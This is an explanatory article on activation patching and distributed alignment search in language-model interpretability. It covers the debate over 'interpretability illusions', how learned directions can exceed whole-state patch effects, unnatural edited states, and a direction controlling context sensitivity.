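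The feed-forward step turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on its output. Most of the learned direction's effect disappears when its component in those dimensions is removed. Replacing all the activations, rather than one direction, slightly strengthens the original answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices, so such an effect doesn't require the layer to have learned anything.

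The evidence for the residual-stream direction was much stronger. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, and the heads known to produce the position signal write to it. Makelov and colleagues argue that patches there are less prone to the problem because every earlier update at that position must pass through the residual stream, whereas the signal can bypass a feed-forward step.

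They also trained directions to change single facts in GPT-2 XL, such as making the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect again vanished without the disconnected part. Patching along one direction is closely related to a popular way of editing facts, which adds a rank-one matrix to a layer's weights. They built one-direction interventions that imitated such edits, and these also depended on the disconnected part. This may explain why researchers can edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

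### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as a real part of how a network represents information, and think a good method should find them.

Their main technical argument uses a toy network from the original paper. It copies an input $x$ to three hidden numbers $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the third number carries $x$ to the output. Patching that number from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ correctly gives 5. But the part of $(0, 0, 1)$ that affects the output is only $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this shorter vector gives 1.8, or 20% of the full change. The test used to reject the feed-forward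 direction would therefore also reject $(0, 0, 1)$, which is the correct direction here.

This result depends on the remaining vector's length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length one, which they expect to make the loss of effect larger. In fact, rescaling removes the loss in this case:

$$d = \frac{(0, 2, 1)}{\sqrt 5}, \qquad \left[d \cdot (4, 0, 4)\right] d = (0,\ 1.6,\ 0.8), \qquad \text{output} = 2(1.6) + (1 + 0.8) = 5$$

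The misleading direction in this network, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling and 100% with it. Neither version of the test distinguishes the two directions, because the output depends on only one direction and the remaining vector always lies along it. The test is more informative in a real feed-forward step, which passes on hundreds of dimensions, but the toy network shows that it isn't conclusive. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the hidden numbers would swap the roles of the "faithful" and "illusory" directions in this network.

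Wu and colleagues also consider the feed-forward result too weak to count as a discovery. The patch flipped only 4.2% of answers, on a task where GPT-2 is 91.6% accurate. Their own training runs gave similar results, with 70% of answers flipped by patching the residual stream and 4% by patching the feed-forward activations. They warn that the fractional measure can exaggerate an effect, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half the margin but changes nothing in practice. That concern doesn't apply here, because the average margin was about 3.5 logits and removing 46.7% of it lowers it by roughly 1.6. Several components usually contribute to such a signal, so a component that shifts the margin this far matters even if it flips few answers alone.

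Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and evaluated on the same pair of facts, so it could succeed by learning to return one answer. In the published version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), now including Geiger, write that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. The name-order direction, however, did work on new sentences.

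Part of the disagreement is about what to call the effect, since both sides accept that the feed-forward direction can move the output. But replacing all of the layer's activations moves the margin by 8% the wrong way, so the layer as a whole doesn't pass this signal on when the names change order. The learned direction can therefore control the output even though the model doesn't normally use it to do so. Alternatively, the layer may contain two opposing signals that cancel, and the patch may copy only one. Makelov and colleagues show that this description is mathematically equivalent, but find it implausible that most feed-forward layers would contain such pairs.

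### Why a part can do more than the whole

A learned direction can also exaggerate an effect that is real. *Whose Effect Is It?*, by Tanyel and Ayvaz, explains when this happens. Let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be perpendicular directions of length one that together span the whole state. To first order, patching along $u_k$ changes the margin by $(w \cdot u_k)(u_k \cdot D)$, and

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (w \cdot u_k)(u_k \cdot D) = w \cdot D$$

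The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the margin in the opposite direction. In the two-number example, the halfway direction contributes 1/2 and the direction perpendicular to it contributes −1/2, which add up to the whole effect of 0.

If the gradient is instead $(1, 1)$, the later layers do read the number that the prompt changes. The whole-state patch and a patch along the true direction of change, $(1, 0)$, each raise the margin by 1. A patch along the direction halfway between the difference and the gradient raises it by 1.207, because it also pushes the second number, which switching the prompt leaves alone. Patching the perpendicular direction as well would undo that push and lower the margin by 0.207. A researcher who picked the direction with the largest effect would therefore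 choose the halfway one, although it isolates the concept less well than $(1, 0)$ does.

For a single pair, the largest effect that any direction can have is

$$\tfrac12\left(w \cdot D + \lVert w \rVert\,\lVert D \rVert\right)$$

which exceeds the whole state's effect unless $w$ and $D$ point the same way. When all pairs share one gradient direction, at an angle $\theta$ to the average change in the state, the largest average effect is $\tfrac12(1 + 1/\cos\theta)$ times that of the whole state. At the readout, the median angle in two-answer tasks was 79.7 degrees, which makes the maximum about 3.3 times the whole state's effect. The angle is so wide because most of what changes in the state has no bearing on those two answers.

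### Where training ends up

DAS chooses a direction according to its loss, though the network determines how large an effect that direction can have. Cross-entropy reaches zero only if the model gives the predicted answer a probability of 1. The model rarely does this even on the source prompt, so the loss favors directions that raise the probability above its value in the source run.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the readout, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as switching the prompt (the full effect). They used 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. When they trained DAS with cross-entropy, its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the full effect, depending on the model. It exceeded the full effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where a single direction could do so. When they instead trained it from the same starting directions to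 minimize the squared distance from each pair's full effect, the result was a median of 3.0% away from the full effect.

Some of the excess might be legitimate if the prompts also differed in something that pushed the answer the other way, because a whole-state patch would copy this opposing information and a good direction would leave it out. Tanyel and Ayvaz could check this on six tasks whose pairs changed a noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". When they changed only the number, the median effect of DAS was 1.20 to 2.14 times the full effect, almost the same as the 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. Any opposing information would therefore have to be in the plural form itself, which these pairs can't separate from number.

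Testing on new prompts doesn't remove the excess either, because a push that works on every prompt also works on new ones. On new prompts about cities and other entities, DAS exceeded the full effect in 223 of the 224 cases where a direction could exceed it. The excess often disappeared only when the new prompts had a different grammatical construction or template.

Inside the network, they compared DAS with whole-state patches at the same 18,221 sites as in their attention experiment. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them (90%), and the median excess at those sites was 14% of the effect of switching the prompt. A partial patch can fail because the information is split between positions, so they also measured how much each site added to a patch of another part of the sentence in the same layer. DAS still exceeded the larger of the two measurements at 15,998 sites.

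At 4,300 sites, replacing the direction learned by DAS changed the output even though replacing the whole state had no significant positive effect by either measurement. Tanyel and Ayvaz call these sites *off-route*. The median effect at these sites was 4% of the full effect, but one in ten was above 43%.

Much of this excess comes from changes in attention. Fixing all later attention weights at their base values removed 58% of it but barely weakened the whole-state patches. How strongly the last token attends to a word depends on the part of that word's state that each head reads. If switching the prompt barely changes that part, a whole-state patch barely changes the attention. Patching a learned direction can use some other difference between the prompts to change that part, just as the mixed direction changed the dormant number. In a film review processed by Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the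 verb's whole state at layer 10 produced 9% of the full effect, while replacing only the DAS direction produced 86%. With attention fixed, replacing the DAS direction produced only 9%.

A directional patch can have a larger effect than a whole-state patch even when the direction wasn't trained. Outside the name task, directional patches along the average difference had 0.88 times the total effect of whole-state patches, and patches along the average gradient had 0.93 times. Patches along the untrained direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. Patching along an average difference is therefore a safer measure of what the model does than patching along a DAS direction, although it can miss more.

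Benchmarks that rank methods by effect size give higher scores for this excess over the whole-state patch. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, DAS had scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt CausalGym's measurements in six models and found that the excess accounted for DAS's entire lead.

### The sentiment direction again

In Tigges and colleagues' sentiment study, replacing the average-difference direction in Pythia-1.4b recovered 73.9% of the margin on template reviews. Replacing a DAS direction in the same model recovered 109.8%, more than the 100% that replacing the whole state would recover.

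Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code on seven models, three times each. Pythia-1.4b scored 114.7% on average, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, which contains both 100% and the published score of 109.8%. The other averages ranged from 79.0% to 198.8%. Only the highest, for Pythia-410m, looked clearly above 100%, and its interval also included 100% after a correction for the small number of runs. The published score is therefore not evidence that the direction outperforms the whole state. It also doesn't show that the direction captures all of the model's sentiment information, because a direction that captured less could reach the same score by overshooting. The code also trained the direction at the adjective alone but applied it at every position, so training did not directly optimise the published score.

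Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a three-step check to separate a model's own effect from the excess. The first step is to measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and take the larger effect. The second is to divide the learned patch's effect by that value and attribute any significant excess above 1 to the choice of direction. The third is to disregard a learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site if the whole state has no significant positive effect. Each case also requires repeating the learned patch with attention fixed. The check needs at most five patched runs per pair and no training.

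They applied it to the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and to one sentence from a second template. All figures are percentages of the effect of switching the prompt:

| Site | Whole state | DAS direction | DAS, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 50% | 31% | 30% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 54% | 53% | 44% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 10% | 86% | 9% |
| Readout | 100% | 298% | 298% |
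| "I", layer 16 | about 0% | 5% | 1% |
| "very" in the second template, layer 12 | about 0% | 49% | 43% |

The whole-state patches show that the adjective at layer 2 is more important than the verb at layer 10, although the DAS column alone would suggest the reverse. Attention does not contribute to the excess at the readout, because no attention step follows the readout.

The check measures the size of an effect, so it can't establish that a direction is the right one. In the toy network, the misleading direction has the same effect as the whole state and would pass. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), although there is independent evidence that the model uses it. A ratio below 1 isn't necessarily a failure, since patching a direction at one site may have a smaller effect than that site has together with another.

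### States that no prompt produces

A directional patch always inserts an amount taken from a real prompt, but the resulting state may not resemble any that the model produces. Grant and colleagues prove this for the simplest patches, which copy some of the numbers from one state into another. Suppose a model's states for one class fill a disc of radius 1. The states $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both lie on its edge. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre and well outside the disc. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the patched numbers.

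They also measured the problem in practice. They edited states by patching along average differences, reconstructing the states with sparse autoencoders, or applying a version of DAS that learns how many dimensions to replace. With all three methods, the edited states differed from natural ones more than samples of natural states differed from each other.

An unnatural state can still be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix $W$ and the unnatural part $e$ satisfies $We = 0$, then $W(h + e) = Wh$, and nothing downstream changes. Grant and colleagues call a departure *pernicious* if it activates a normally unused pathway or changes the model's behaviour in ways that the experiment doesn't measure. Which departures matter depends on the claim, as the toy network shows. With inputs 1 and 5, its natural states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Patching the third number gives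 $(1, 0, 5)$, and patching the misleading direction gives $(3, 2, 1)$. Both produce an output of 5, and no input produces either state. The state $(1, 0, 5)$ is unnatural only because its first number keeps its old value, and the output ignores that number. With $(3, 2, 1)$, the output depends on the second number, which is zero in every natural state. That dependence doesn't affect a claim about the output, but it invalidates a claim about which hidden number carries the signal.

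Checking the size of the edit won't detect such cases, because a directional patch is never longer than the pair's own difference. Grant and colleagues partly address the problem by adding a term to the training loss that keeps edited states closer to natural ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the added term reduced the gap between edited and natural states without lowering accuracy. In small artificial tasks, a version limited to the dimensions that matter for the task also made patches more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. They present this as a first step. Keeping edited states close to natural ones doesn't necessarily prevent an inflated effect, since even a small push in a sensitive direction can cause one.

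### A direction for trusting the context

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and asked for the capital of France. Each prompt also included an instruction either to use only the context or to ignore it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task and then trained a direction $u$ at the last token of layer 16. The two prompts in each training pair differed only in the instruction, and the loss was cross-entropy on the source prompt's answer, as in ordinary DAS.

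They then removed the instruction from the prompt and set the state's component along $u$ to a fixed value $c$:

$$h \leftarrow h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

Unlike steering, this method erases the state's old value along $u$ before adding the new one, so the final value along $u$ doesn't depend on the starting value. With $c = 6$ the model should answer "London", and with $c = -6$ it should answer "Paris". It gave the right answer under both settings for 83% of questions, compared with 95% when it was given written instructions. Using the same direction, the original model, before any fine-tuning, scored 73%, well above its own score with written instructions. The base model, which had never learned to follow instructions, scored 0% without examples.

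Two fixed values are therefore enough to control most of these answers, without a source run to set the value for each prompt. This makes sense for a choice between two options that works the same way for every question. The 83% result is good evidence that the direction can control the answer, but because Minder and colleagues trained it to have that effect, the result alone is little evidence of whether the model normally uses it.

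Other results make it more likely that the model uses this direction. In early experiments, replacing the last token's whole state switched the model between the two kinds of answer from about layer 16 onwards. The model's own state therefore carries the instruction at this site, so the site is unlikely to be outside the path the model normally uses. The direction also lies in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer misleading results.

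Minder and colleagues also compared several versions of the model. Versions whose states differed more along $u$ between the two instructions performed the task better, with a correlation of 0.908. They take this as evidence that models that do the task well set this value themselves. But a mixed direction could produce the same pattern. In the two-number example, the base and source states differ by 0.71 along the halfway direction, and all of that difference comes from the part that has no effect on the output.

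A direct test would separately patch the whole state, the learned direction $u$, and the average difference between the two instructions at layer 16 on the same prompts, then compare how far each patch moves the margin between "London" and "Paris". If all three had similar effects, the training objective would probably explain little of $u$'s effect. If $u$ moved the margin much further than the other two, part of its success would come from overshooting. The fixed values, 6 and −6, also need checking because they were the settings that worked best on validation prompts. Comparing them with the values of $u \cdot h$ that the written instructions produce would show whether the edit stays within the model's normal range.
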